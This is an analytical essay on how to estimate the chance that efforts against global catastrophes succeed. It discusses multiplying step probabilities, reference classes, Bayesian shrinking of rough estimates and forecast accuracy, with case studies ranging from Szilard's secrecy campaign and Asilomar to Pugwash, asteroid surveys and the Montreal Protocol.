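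Adding steps lowers the estimate, even when each new step seems likely. Suppose someone adds three steps: governments adopt the safeguards, companies follow the rules, and no rival country evades them. If each has an 80 percent chance, the estimate falls from 7.7 to 3.9 percent. Ten steps at 80 percent each give about 11 percent, and twenty give about 1 percent. Some of this reduction may be justified, because plans do fail at stages that nobody thought to list. But the talk's 40 percent for putting safeguards in place may already cover adoption and compliance, in which case the longer list counts the same obstacles twice.

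People also tend to forget that success at one step often makes the next more likely. A government that has just signed a treaty is more likely than usual to pass a law enforcing it. If the treaty has a 50 percent chance, and the law has a 90 percent chance once the treaty exists, the chance of both is 45 percent. Someone who gives the law a 50 percent chance because half of such laws pass will estimate the chance of both at 25 percent.

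Yudkowsky mainly complains that people list the steps that could go wrong and leave out the other ways to succeed. He imagines Fermi driving his estimate far below 10 percent by adding steps such as persuading the military to pay attention. If a route has three independent ways of working, each with a 7.7 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.923³, or about 21 percent. Counting only one of them gives an estimate that is too low by almost two thirds.

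An argument about cryonics under the same post shows both kinds of omission. Cryonics is the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death, in the hope that future technology can revive them. One commenter put the chance of revival at 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2, or about 5 percent. These are the probabilities that preserving the brain preserves the mind, that freezing keeps the necessary information, that a future society learns to recover it, and that the company keeps the body frozen until then. Another reader pointed out that the person must also die in a way that allows good preservation. A third had looked up causes of death for people like himself and found that more than half were sudden or destructive. If that rules out half of all cases, the estimate falls from 5 percent to about 2.5 percent.

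Yudkowsky responded that the list also left out alternatives. For instance, if the company failed, another might take over the bodies, which he said had already happened once. The first commenter replied that he needed only a lower bound, to show that the chance wasn't tiny. Leaving out alternatives does make an estimate too low. But the commenter's 5 percent wasn't a lower bound until he had included every necessary step, because leaving one out makes an estimate too high.

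The critic's objection to the talk's last factor can greatly lower the result. If three quarters of the successes credited to current work would have happened anyway, the factor should be 7.5 percent instead of 30, and the product falls from 7.7 to 1.9 percent.

Comparing two futures often makes this easier to estimate. Suppose humanity has a 40 percent chance of putting safeguards in place if the group does its work and a 37 percent chance if it doesn't. The group then adds 3 percentage points. Multiplying by the 64 percent chance that the safeguards are needed again gives 1.9 percentage points. To make the comparison, the estimator has to consider what other people would do if the group didn't exist. The word "reason" in the original calculation makes that easy to overlook.

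### Reference classes

Another approach starts from past cases. A reference class is a set of cases similar to the new one, and its base rate is the share that succeeded. If 3 of 60 comparable campaigns achieved their goal, the estimate for a new one starts at 5 percent. Forecasters don't need to imagine every step, because the base rate already includes the effect of obstacles that past organisers hadn't foreseen.

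Yudkowsky objects to reference classes that nobody can escape. His examples are classing Szilard with "people who think the fate of the world depends on them" and classing chain reactions with amazing new energy sources. Most members of the first class are deluded, so the base rate of being right is tiny. But anyone who discovers a real threat to the world and tries to stop it also belongs to that class. If they all followed a rule of ignoring what they had found, they would ignore it even on a planet in real danger. Yudkowsky rejects any rule with this result, and he thinks worrying about one's reference class is wasted effort compared with working on the problem.

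The case for using base rates is that people who think they are exceptions are usually wrong, and feel just as sure as those who are right. One commenter gave the example of nuclear fusion, which people have described as thirty years from commercial use since the mid-twentieth century. Anyone who had classed it with overpromised energy sources would have made better forecasts than the optimists. Others replied that the forecasts of the 1970s had assumed large budgets that governments never provided. If so, the record is better evidence about research funding than about whether fusion is feasible, and it is weak evidence about a project that is already funded.

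The two positions are easier to reconcile if the base rate is only a starting point. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who think the world depends on them is right, and one of them has evidence that those who are right are 100 times as likely to have as those who are deluded. The odds that this person is right rise from 1 to 999 to 100 to 999, or about 9 percent. A person can therefore overcome the low base rate, but only with evidence that deluded people seldom have, which rules out strong conviction. Szilard could point to a measurement that any well-equipped physicist could make, which is much better evidence than his confidence.

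The estimator still has to choose the class. Karnofsky's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011) gives the example of a charity that treats children for worms. The relevant average could be that of deworming charities, health charities, all charities or all attempts to do good, and nobody has reliable figures for any of them. A proposed treaty on AI presents the same problem, since it resembles nuclear weapons treaties in some ways and pollution treaties in others. An estimator can try several classes and see how far the answers differ. If they range from 1 to 20 percent, quoting only one hides most of the uncertainty.

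The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to set the starting probability of claims about enormous influence, which writers call the leverage penalty. Only about one person in N can be in a position to decide the fate of N others, so a claim to be in that position should start with a probability of about 1/N. A promise to save a googol lives then starts with about a 1 in a googol chance of being true, and the expected number of lives saved is about one however large the promise.

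The penalty deals with the mugger, but it also makes everyone else's claims very hard to support. Yudkowsky calculated that a project that could affect 10^50 future lives would need 166 bits of evidence to overcome it, where each bit doubles the odds. Ordinary research can't provide that much, because the chance that the researchers are mistaken or deluded is far greater than 1 in 10^50. Someone who combines the penalty with normal caution about evidence has therefore decided in advance that nobody can protect a very large future. The penalty also barely helps people choose between routes that protect the same future, because it divides the value of each by the same number.

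### Shrinking rough estimates

Karnofsky's 2011 post describes a way to combine a base rate with a specific calculation. In his first example, a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars is a safer choice than one with three reviews averaging 5. The website BeerAdvocate accounted for this difference by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. A beer with three real five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

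For charities and other projects, the prior takes the place of the imaginary reviews. The prior is what someone would expect before seeing the calculation, and the adjusted estimate is an average of the two, weighted by how precise each one is. If s is the standard deviation of the prior and e is the standard deviation of the error in the calculation, then:

adjusted estimate = (prior ÷ s² + calculation ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

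Suppose projects of a certain kind do 1 unit of good on average, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone calculates that a new project will do 10 units, with a standard error of 3. Combining the two gives an adjusted estimate of (1 + 10/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9), or 1.9. With an error of 1, the adjusted estimate would be 5.5, and with an error of 0.1, it would be 9.9. A rough calculation should therefore change people's minds only a little, even if it is as likely to be too low as too high.

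Chances of success can't fall below zero and often differ by factors of ten, so the formula needs to be applied to their logarithms, which Karnofsky notes also works. Suppose routes of some kind typically have a 0.1 percent chance of success, give or take a factor of ten, and a calculation gives a new route 10 percent, also give or take a factor of ten. The adjusted midpoint is 1 percent. If the calculation could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, the midpoint is only about 0.25 percent. Someone deciding whether to back the route should use the average of the possible chances, which is higher than the midpoint because a few of them are very large. When the calculation is uncertain by a factor of ten, the average is between 3 and 4 percent.

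Shrinking matters even more for people who compare many routes and choose the one that looks best. Suppose 20 routes all have a true chance of 5 percent, and each estimate is equally likely to be 2, 5 or 8 percent. The estimates are right on average, but at least one will almost certainly be 8 percent, so a funder who picks the route with the highest estimate will expect an 8 percent chance of success when the true chance is 5 percent. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) discusses this problem, known as the optimizer's curse, and cites Karnofsky's approach as one proposed solution.

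For very rough calculations, Karnofsky assumes that the error grows with the estimate, so a claim of 1,000 units could easily be wrong by 1,000. His prior has a mean of 0, which represents an average project, and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of X with an error of X then shrinks to X ÷ (X² + 1). This adjusted estimate is highest, at 0.5, when X is 1. Above that, the more a mugger promises, the lower the adjusted estimate.

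More evidence can make a high estimate more credible. GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* covers the case where several equally rough but independent estimates agree. The table shows the results of the same formula for different numbers of estimates.

| Size of each rough estimate | One estimate | Four that agree | Twenty-five that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
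| 5 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

A project estimated to produce 10 units deserves less credit than one estimated to produce 1 if each figure rests on a single estimate, but about twice as much if each rests on 25 estimates. Karnofsky concludes that when information is poor, people should examine a project from many angles before refining the headline figure. He warns that separate calculations usually share data and assumptions, so 25 of them may be worth only a few independent ones.

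The results depend heavily on the shape of the prior. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, pointed out that a normal distribution, or bell curve, makes outcomes seven standard deviations above average almost impossible. People who took such a prior literally could never believe, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done 100 times as much good as an ordinary good project. Shulman also derived what he called a "Charity Doomsday Argument" from this prior. If humanity survives to settle other stars, then cheap work such as tracking asteroids has an immense expected value. Since the prior rules out such value, humanity must be doomed. He considered this absurd, because nobody can learn the fate of civilisation from the usual results of charities.

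Karnofsky agreed that a normal prior for lives saved was unreasonable, but thought that a normal prior for the logarithm of lives saved was defensible and that the general pattern would hold for other distributions. Toby Ord replied that even this prior made extreme successes too unlikely and left no room for projects that do harm. He also doubted that errors grow in full proportion to estimates. If the error is half the estimate, the results match the table's column for four estimates, so the adjusted value still falls eventually but starts falling later.

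Shulman's objection shows the formula can't prove that work on existential risk is ineffective. Karnofsky later wrote that he had never claimed it could, and that he opposed only charities that relied on the argument that even a tiny chance would be enough. The case for shrinking a rough estimate remains strong, but people who disagree about the prior will disagree about how much to shrink it.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

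A calculation can also be wrong because its whole argument is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What the report has really estimated is the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The full probability is:

P(X) = P(X if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(X if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

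Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. The second part of the sum is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. If the catastrophe happened, the report's argument would far more likely have been flawed than sound.

The chance that an argument has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though these errors can kill patients. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. Arguments about existential risk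 are usually harder to check than any of these.

Ord and colleagues note that correcting for possible flaws in an argument might barely change a medium probability, for example from 10 percent to 10.001 percent. The correction is likely to matter more for a route's chance of success, because flaws are likely to be more common and the correction will usually be downward. Suppose a team gives its route a 10 percent chance, but its argument has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, in which case the route has only a 0.1 percent chance. The corrected figure is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 7 percent. This is almost a third lower than the team's estimate, but the route is still worth planning around.

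Estimates for long shots are more sensitive to the possibility that the argument behind them is wrong, and correcting for it can raise a long shot's chances as well as lower them. If a critic calculates that a scheme has a one-in-a-billion chance, most of its real chance of success may come from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. This doesn't make the scheme attractive. But a difference between one in a billion and one in ten billion is not a good reason to rank one long shot above another, because it is much smaller than the chance that either argument is wrong.

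Karnofsky criticised this approach in an exchange with Ord. He objected to people giving their own argument a 90 or 99.99 percent chance of being wrong and then taking its conclusion at face value for the remaining probability, because an enormous payoff can still dominate the result. Ord answered that his method follows ordinary probability theory without assuming a normal prior. They disagree mainly about how seriously to take the conclusion when nobody can find a flaw in the argument. The dispute matters less for a route's chance of success than for the mugger, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

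Two people can also give a route the same chance of success with very different confidence in their reasoning. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* says that people should be more hesitant to act on the less certain reasoning, even when the final probabilities are equal. Funders can often wait or pay for more research, and a small study is more likely to change a poorly tested estimate of 10 percent than a well-tested one, so they have good reason to investigate the poorly tested one before committing much money. It is hard to see a reason for the extra hesitation when someone has only one chance to act and has already made every adjustment to the estimate.

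### How accurate are such forecasts?

Some funders check their own predictions. Open Philanthropy's staff often attach forecasts to grants, such as a 70 percent chance that an organisation reaches a milestone within a year. In 2022 Open Philanthropy published results for the 743 forecasts it had scored. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events the staff considered 70 percent likely happened about 70 percent of the time.

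The forecasts were worse at separating successes from failures. Their average Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, was 0.217. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The forecasts were also about events that staff could observe within a few years, and a grantee can hire the researchers it promised and publish every paper on time without making a catastrophe any less likely.

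Checking low probabilities takes many more cases. Imagine a funder that gives 100 independent routes a 5 percent chance each, and only two succeed. If the 5 percent was right, two or fewer would still succeed about 12 percent of the time, so the funder couldn't be confident that its estimates were too high. There aren't 100 independent routes to preventing an AI catastrophe, and even if there were, people couldn't wait for all of them to finish.

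Forecasts of existential risk also differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 1 percent. Months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap. In 2025, the institute found that the two groups' shorter-term forecasts had been about equally accurate, which gives little reason to prefer either group's forecast of extinction.

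In another 2025 study, the institute asked specialists in biology and biosecurity how much particular safeguards would help. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of leading virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. It fell back to 0.4 percent with both mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and strong safeguards on AI models.

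According to these figures, the two measures together would remove almost three quarters of the risk. Planners need this kind of estimate, but it assumes that the measures are in place. If a campaign had a 20 percent chance of getting governments and companies to adopt both, it would lower the annual risk by 0.2 × 1.1, or about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate also concerns an epidemic far short of extinction, and the measures might not reduce the risk of extinction by the same proportion.

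Most of the experts in the study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but a model that OpenAI released in April 2025 had already done so when researchers gave it the test. The experts could still be right about the safeguards, since their mistake was about when the danger would arrive. But it suggests that their other figures need wide margins of error, especially since nobody can check them yet.

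## How often have small groups changed the odds of a global catastrophe?

Forecasts of whether new efforts will succeed lack a base rate, and past attempts to prevent global disasters could provide one. A group that achieved its goal counts as a success only if the world became safer and would not have done so without the group.

### Szilard's secrecy campaign

Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission. He patented the idea in 1934 and later persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study by its researcher Katja Grace, concludes that the patent neither hid the technology nor interested the military. In Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian of nuclear secrecy sees no good reason for anyone in 1934 to have thought the idea would work. Szilard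 didn't know which reaction would release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and many of his guesses were wrong.

After the discovery of fission, Szilard tried to stop physicists from publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb. *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart's account of the campaign, is based on private papers and interviews. Szilard and three other refugee physicists in the United States, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Victor Weisskopf, formed the core of the campaign. They proposed that physicists keep sending papers to journals, to protect credit for their discoveries, but that the journals delay printing anything dangerous. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share the manuscripts privately. Within weeks, a second American laboratory and two leading British physicists had promised support. Niels Bohr went along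 with the plan, although he doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts.

A secrecy pact can fail if one person refuses to join, as Frédéric Joliot did in Paris. He disliked secrecy in science and found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to a pact that seemed to come from two refugees with little standing. A mistaken press report had also led his team to think that Americans had already published their main result. In April 1939 the team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

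Secrecy worked better in 1940. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors, and a senior colleague persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon would work in a reactor. German scientists later measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. That summer Gregory Breit, a physicist on a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any fission papers before publication. Within a few weeks he had imposed complete censorship on American fission research. Breit had an official position that Szilard lacked, and France was falling to the German army as he wrote.

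Weart thinks publishing the carbon measurement might have changed the course of the war. MIRI more cautiously concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project but may not have mattered much, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

Szilard's best-known act was the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in August 1939, warning that Germany might build atomic bombs. Wellerstein disputes the claim, common in popular histories, that the letter started the Manhattan Project, and he doubts that the bomb would have come any later without it. He admits that he puts this more strongly than most historians, but doesn't expect serious ones to find it very controversial. Roosevelt responded to the letter by setting up a small committee to pay for experiments, and by about 1941 American officials thought a bomb was probably too difficult to build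 during the war. They changed course because of a British study, the MAUD report, whose conclusions persuaded Vannevar Bush, a senior science administrator with the power to expand the programme. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the report built on calculations by two other refugees, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch.

If the letter did speed up the bomb, it may have increased the danger to humanity. *Are you really in a race?* points out that Germany decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, and argues that the American one mainly hastened a dangerous technology. Szilard couldn't have known that in 1939, and his fear was reasonable. But the letter is poor evidence that small groups can lower existential risk, since it either changed little or may have made matters worse.

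### Asilomar

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium. The laboratory planned to put the result into living bacteria, but another scientist, Robert Pollack, objected that this might be dangerous. Berg consulted colleagues and put the experiment on hold. According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a committee chaired by Berg called in 1974 for a voluntary pause on some kinds of experiment, and everyone observed it. In February 1975 Berg and four other organisers brought scientists from around the world to a conference at Asilomar in California, which ended the pause and recommended safety rules. The National Institutes of Health made the rules a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

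The organisers were respected scientists in a small field, and three of them later won Nobel Prizes. Many participants also feared that the government would regulate them if they did nothing. On the last night, a law professor, Roger Dworkin, explained what might happen to scientists if their research harmed anyone. His talk frightened the participants into producing recommendations the next day.

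The conference's organisers achieved nearly everything they set out to do, but the dangers they feared turned out to be almost non-existent. The conference improved general laboratory safety. It may also have drawn attention away from natural biological weapons, according to David Baltimore, one of the organisers.

Grace also considers what the rules would have achieved if the danger had been real. If organisms escaped from laboratories about once a month and each escape caused only stomach aches, rules that halved the rate of escapes would halve the problem. But if the first escape would destroy civilisation, the same rules would delay the disaster by about a month. The scientists might not have accepted a much longer pause, since several noticed that people tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

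Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a few scientists can persuade a whole field to stop for several months, but much weaker evidence that they could stop it for good. Martin Rees, the astronomer, suspects that even a voluntary agreement like Asilomar's would be harder to reach today, because competition and commercial pressure are stronger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* found only six cases somewhat similar to AI development, including Asilomar and Szilard's campaign. Self-governance was more likely in small fields, with support from journals and prominent scientists, and when the government seemed ready to step in.

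### Pugwash and the test ban

In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met privately in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The Pugwash conferences continued for decades on very little money. According to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, the American group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, or about $500,000 today, but received $21,000 in 1964. The participants had no power to negotiate, but some had access to people who did.

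Admirers of the Pugwash conferences give them some of the credit for the 1963 treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. People closely involved in the negotiations said the conferences had helped. A lecture hosted by ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, quotes a 1972 Soviet assessment that traces the test ban and several other treaties to Pugwash proposals. The assessment comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, who was not a neutral judge, since he co-chaired a Soviet-American group that met after the conferences (von Hippel 2025).

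The treaty also had many other possible causes. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records 353 meetings between American, British and Soviet negotiators before the Soviet Union walked out in January 1962. That October the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and the following June John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev agreed in secret messages to hold new talks. Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* (2023) credits the wider disarmament campaign, a mass movement. Earlier efforts had failed even with official backing. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes a pause in testing that began in 1958 and ended nearly three years later, when the Soviet Union resumed its tests. The two sides had never agreed on how to verify compliance.

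Historians have a stronger case for Pugwash's influence on the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. American scientists argued that such defences would encourage each side to build more missiles to overwhelm them. They convinced Soviet scientists, who made the argument to their own leaders. Physics Today's review of *Unarmed Forces*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's book on these contacts, calls his argument for their influence powerful. Von Hippel gives some credit on the American side to suburban residents. The army planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and Congress began to listen to scientific critics only after the public objected.

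In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Rani examined Evangelista's evidence and concluded that Pugwash probably made a significant contribution. But she thought it equally likely that Soviet leaders would have agreed to limits anyway, since they already had other reasons to favour them. Taken literally, this means there is about an even chance that the scientists changed the outcome in what may be the strongest example of their influence.

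Other historians are less impressed or less certain. In a book about the organisation, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) refer to its "modest impact on world politics". *Pugwash literature review* (Rubinson, 2019) lists obstacles to a firm judgement, including private meetings and the lack of a central archive.

Even if Pugwash brought about the test ban, it is hard to tell how much the ban reduced the risk of nuclear war. It ended most radioactive fallout from tests, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground, and the world's stockpile of nuclear weapons had roughly doubled by 1986. The best argument for a larger effect is that the treaty made later agreements easier by showing that rivals could reach them.

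### Asteroids and ozone

The results of asteroid surveys are much easier to measure. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and two colleagues proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Only a few astronomers were then looking for objects that might hit the Earth, and they urged NASA to pay for a systematic search. Politicians became more interested in 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least 1 kilometre across within ten years. It reached the goal only a few years late, spending about $4 million a year for most of the period. Astronomers have now found about 95 percent of the estimated 900 objects of that size.

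None of the large asteroids they found is expected to hit the Earth in the next century. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hits in an average century at 1 in 6,000. He puts it at 1 in 120,000 for the next hundred years, because only undiscovered asteroids are still a concern. The surveys would have prevented a disaster only if an asteroid had been on course for the Earth and engineers had managed to deflect it. The search therefore had an excellent chance of meeting its goal but, on Ord's figures, less than a 1 in 6,000 chance of averting an impact this century.

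Smaller objects have proved harder to find. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 percent of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. By 2025 astronomers had found less than half, partly because the task needs larger telescopes and much more money.

The campaign to protect the ozone layer dealt with damage that had already begun. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so its loss would cause more skin cancer and damage crops. Rowland and Molina published their results, testified to politicians and called for a ban. The chemical industry disputed their theory, but the United States banned most spray cans containing CFCs in 1978.

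Progress then slowed until 1985, when three scientists at the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs. Later amendments required a complete phase-out, which the development of substitutes made easier. The United Nations' 2022 assessment found that countries had phased out nearly 99 percent of the controlled substances, and projected that Antarctic ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2066. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues simulated a world that never regulated CFCs and found that it would lose two thirds of its ozone by 2065.

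Historians can trace the path from Molina and Rowland's chemistry to the treaty with unusual confidence, but it is less clear how much depended on those two people. Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone had separately shown that chlorine could destroy ozone, and the hole over Antarctica would have led others to investigate. Molina and Rowland may have brought the treaty forward by several years, which matters a great deal because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The loss of ozone would have been a global disaster but probably not an existential one.

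### Two plans to control nuclear weapons

Several of the scientists who built the atomic bomb foresaw a nuclear arms race before the war ended. A group in Chicago wrote the Franck Report, which discussed international control and inspection, and Szilard asked Einstein to help him get an appointment with Roosevelt, who died before they could meet (CERN Courier). Langosco (2022, *Linkpost*) discusses a study by Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis of why these scientists failed to influence decisions about the bomb. Langosco is not fully convinced by the study's strongest claim, that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions, but accepts that outsiders need to understand the institutions they hope to influence.

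A better-connected group got much further. Vannevar Bush pressed the Secretary of War to support international control and warned President Truman in September 1945 about a secret arms race. Early in 1946, five consultants to the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, drew up a plan for an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. If a country built such a plant itself, other countries would know at once that it was breaking the rules.

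Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, with added penalties that no country could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before any system of control began, and the Americans wanted the controls first. In December a United Nations commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

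The failure shows how little access to leaders can achieve alone. Vannevar Bush could speak directly to the president and Oppenheimer helped write American policy, but neither could make Joseph Stalin accept foreign inspectors. Their experience tempers Elliott Thornley's encouraging point that most people are only a few acquaintances away from a president. Some historians doubt that any proposal could have persuaded Stalin, while others think Baruch's changes ruined a small chance of agreement.

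The world government movement had many more supporters. They believed that nuclear war was inevitable unless countries gave up some of their independence to a global federation. By 1949 the main American group, United World Federalists, had nearly 50,000 members. More than 100 members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a resolution in favour of the idea, and about 20 state legislatures had passed similar ones. No major government had agreed to give up any power, but an observer in 1949 could have mistaken this support for a good chance of success. The movement collapsed after the Korean War began in 1950, and several of the states withdrew their support.

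### Success rates for lobbying and protest

Researchers have measured success more systematically in ordinary politics. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues, most of them obscure, for four years. These were the issues that a random sample of American lobbyists, weighted toward the most active, had worked on most recently. *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), by William Gamson, studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns around the world to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence.

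| Study | What counted as success | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | Policy changed within four years | About 40 percent |
| Gamson | The group won new benefits for the people it represented | 49 percent |
| Chenoweth and Stephan, nonviolent campaigns, 1900–2006 | The campaign achieved its main goal | 53 percent |
| Chenoweth and Stephan, violent campaigns, 1900–2006 | The campaign achieved its main goal | 26 percent |
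| Chenoweth's later count, nonviolent campaigns since 2010 | The campaign achieved its main goal | Under 34 percent |

These rates are high, but each study leaves out many early failures. Baumgartner and colleagues started from issues that already had professional lobbyists. Gamson took his groups from history books, which rarely mention groups that disbanded early. Chenoweth and Stephan required at least 1,000 participants. Suppose that only one in ten attempts to start a campaign reaches that size, and that half of those succeed. Someone starting a new campaign would then have a 5 percent chance of success, even though the published rate would be 50 percent.

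The lobbying figure also counts any significant or modest change of policy, including changes that some of the lobbyists opposed. A group that wanted a particular change therefore had, on average, less than a 40 percent chance of getting it. Baumgartner and colleagues found that money made surprisingly little difference to who won, partly because wealthy organisations were often on both sides. The main advantage belonged to defenders of existing policy, which would help a group protecting a current treaty and hinder one seeking a new treaty.

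A group's chance of success also depends on how ambitious its goals are. The groups Gamson studied did much better when they sought concessions from their opponents than when they tried to replace them, which almost always failed. The plan for international control and the world government movement both needed powerful states to give up something they considered essential, while the Montreal Protocol mainly required companies to sell different chemicals. The nonviolent campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied did achieve ambitious goals. But those campaigns usually had mass support, and larger ones were more likely to win, so they provide little evidence about what a dozen scientists can do.

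A campaign that changes policy may not make a catastrophe less likely, because the policy might not work or governments might have adopted it anyway.

### Why famous cases do not give a success rate

Of the seven efforts described above, two clearly achieved their goals and reduced a real danger: the asteroid surveys and the campaign to protect the ozone layer. That is 29 percent, but the figure depends on which cases people remember. Suppose 100 groups each have a 2 percent chance of preventing a disaster. On average, two succeed. If historians write about both successes and only two of the 98 failures, half of the recorded attempts will have succeeded.

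Rani's study of Pugwash drew this criticism from a reader writing a doctorate on arms control, who worried that Rani had picked the case for its outcome. Rani replied that she wanted to know how much good unofficial diplomacy could do at its best, not what a typical dialogue achieves. That is a reasonable aim, since a funder may be willing to pay for many failures to get one large success. But the funder still needs to know how many failures to expect, and can't learn that from a study of the best case.

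Popular history also tends to exaggerate the role of individuals. Wellerstein says that popular accounts focus on Szilard partly because he is fun to write about, while academic historians pay more attention to the institutions that produced the bomb. Readers of the popular accounts will overestimate what a determined outsider can achieve. The historical record also cannot include a failure that killed everyone. A bias in the other direction is possible, because a group that quietly prevents a disaster may leave no trace too.

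AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) looked for past efforts that resembled AI safety work. To qualify, an effort had to begin at least 15 years before an unfamiliar danger, with little support from leading scientists and few chances to learn from mistakes. The report listed only four that fitted reasonably well, all concerning nuclear weapons: Szilard's patent, his secrecy campaign, his letter to Roosevelt, and a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells. Four cases are too few to calculate a success rate. They also don't show whether such efforts usually fail or are rarely attempted, a difference that matters to anyone thinking of starting one.

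The clear successes had advantages that many efforts lack. Astronomers could photograph asteroids, and atmospheric scientists could measure the loss of ozone, so sceptics could check the evidence. Both remedies were cheap compared with the damage they might prevent, and neither required rival armies to trust each other. The danger from advanced AI is harder to measure, and a treaty to slow its development would cost companies and governments far more than the search for asteroids did. Ord (2022) gives a similar warning about the history of the atomic bomb, comparing it to a traveller's account of a nearby country, which can alert readers to dangers but should not be used as a map.

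### What range of probabilities can the record support?

The record gives some evidence against the most pessimistic view, that every serious effort to prevent a global catastrophe has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If that were true, people would need to make about 20,000 efforts to expect two clear successes. Nobody has counted the efforts since the Second World War, but 20,000 seems far too many if each has to be a complete approach, such as a treaty campaign or a detection programme. Two successes would imply an average chance of 0.1 percent if there were 2,000 efforts, 1 percent if there were 200, and 5 percent if there were 40.

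An average in this range can hide very different odds. Suppose four of 200 efforts had visible evidence, a cheap remedy and a 50 percent chance of success each, while the other 196 had no chance. The average would still be 1 percent. The two successes therefore can't show that a difficult route has a medium probability, because both may have come from the easy group.

A serious effort has perhaps a 10 to 50 percent chance of reaching its goal when people can measure the danger and the remedy is cheap. The surveys of large asteroids, the Montreal Protocol and the results for lobbying all fit that range. For an unfamiliar danger whose remedy requires rival governments to make sacrifices, anything from well below 1 percent to about 10 percent is defensible. These ranges are judgements about the chance that a whole route succeeds. A group's own contribution to that chance is smaller if someone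 else would have done the same work a few years later, as may be true of ozone.

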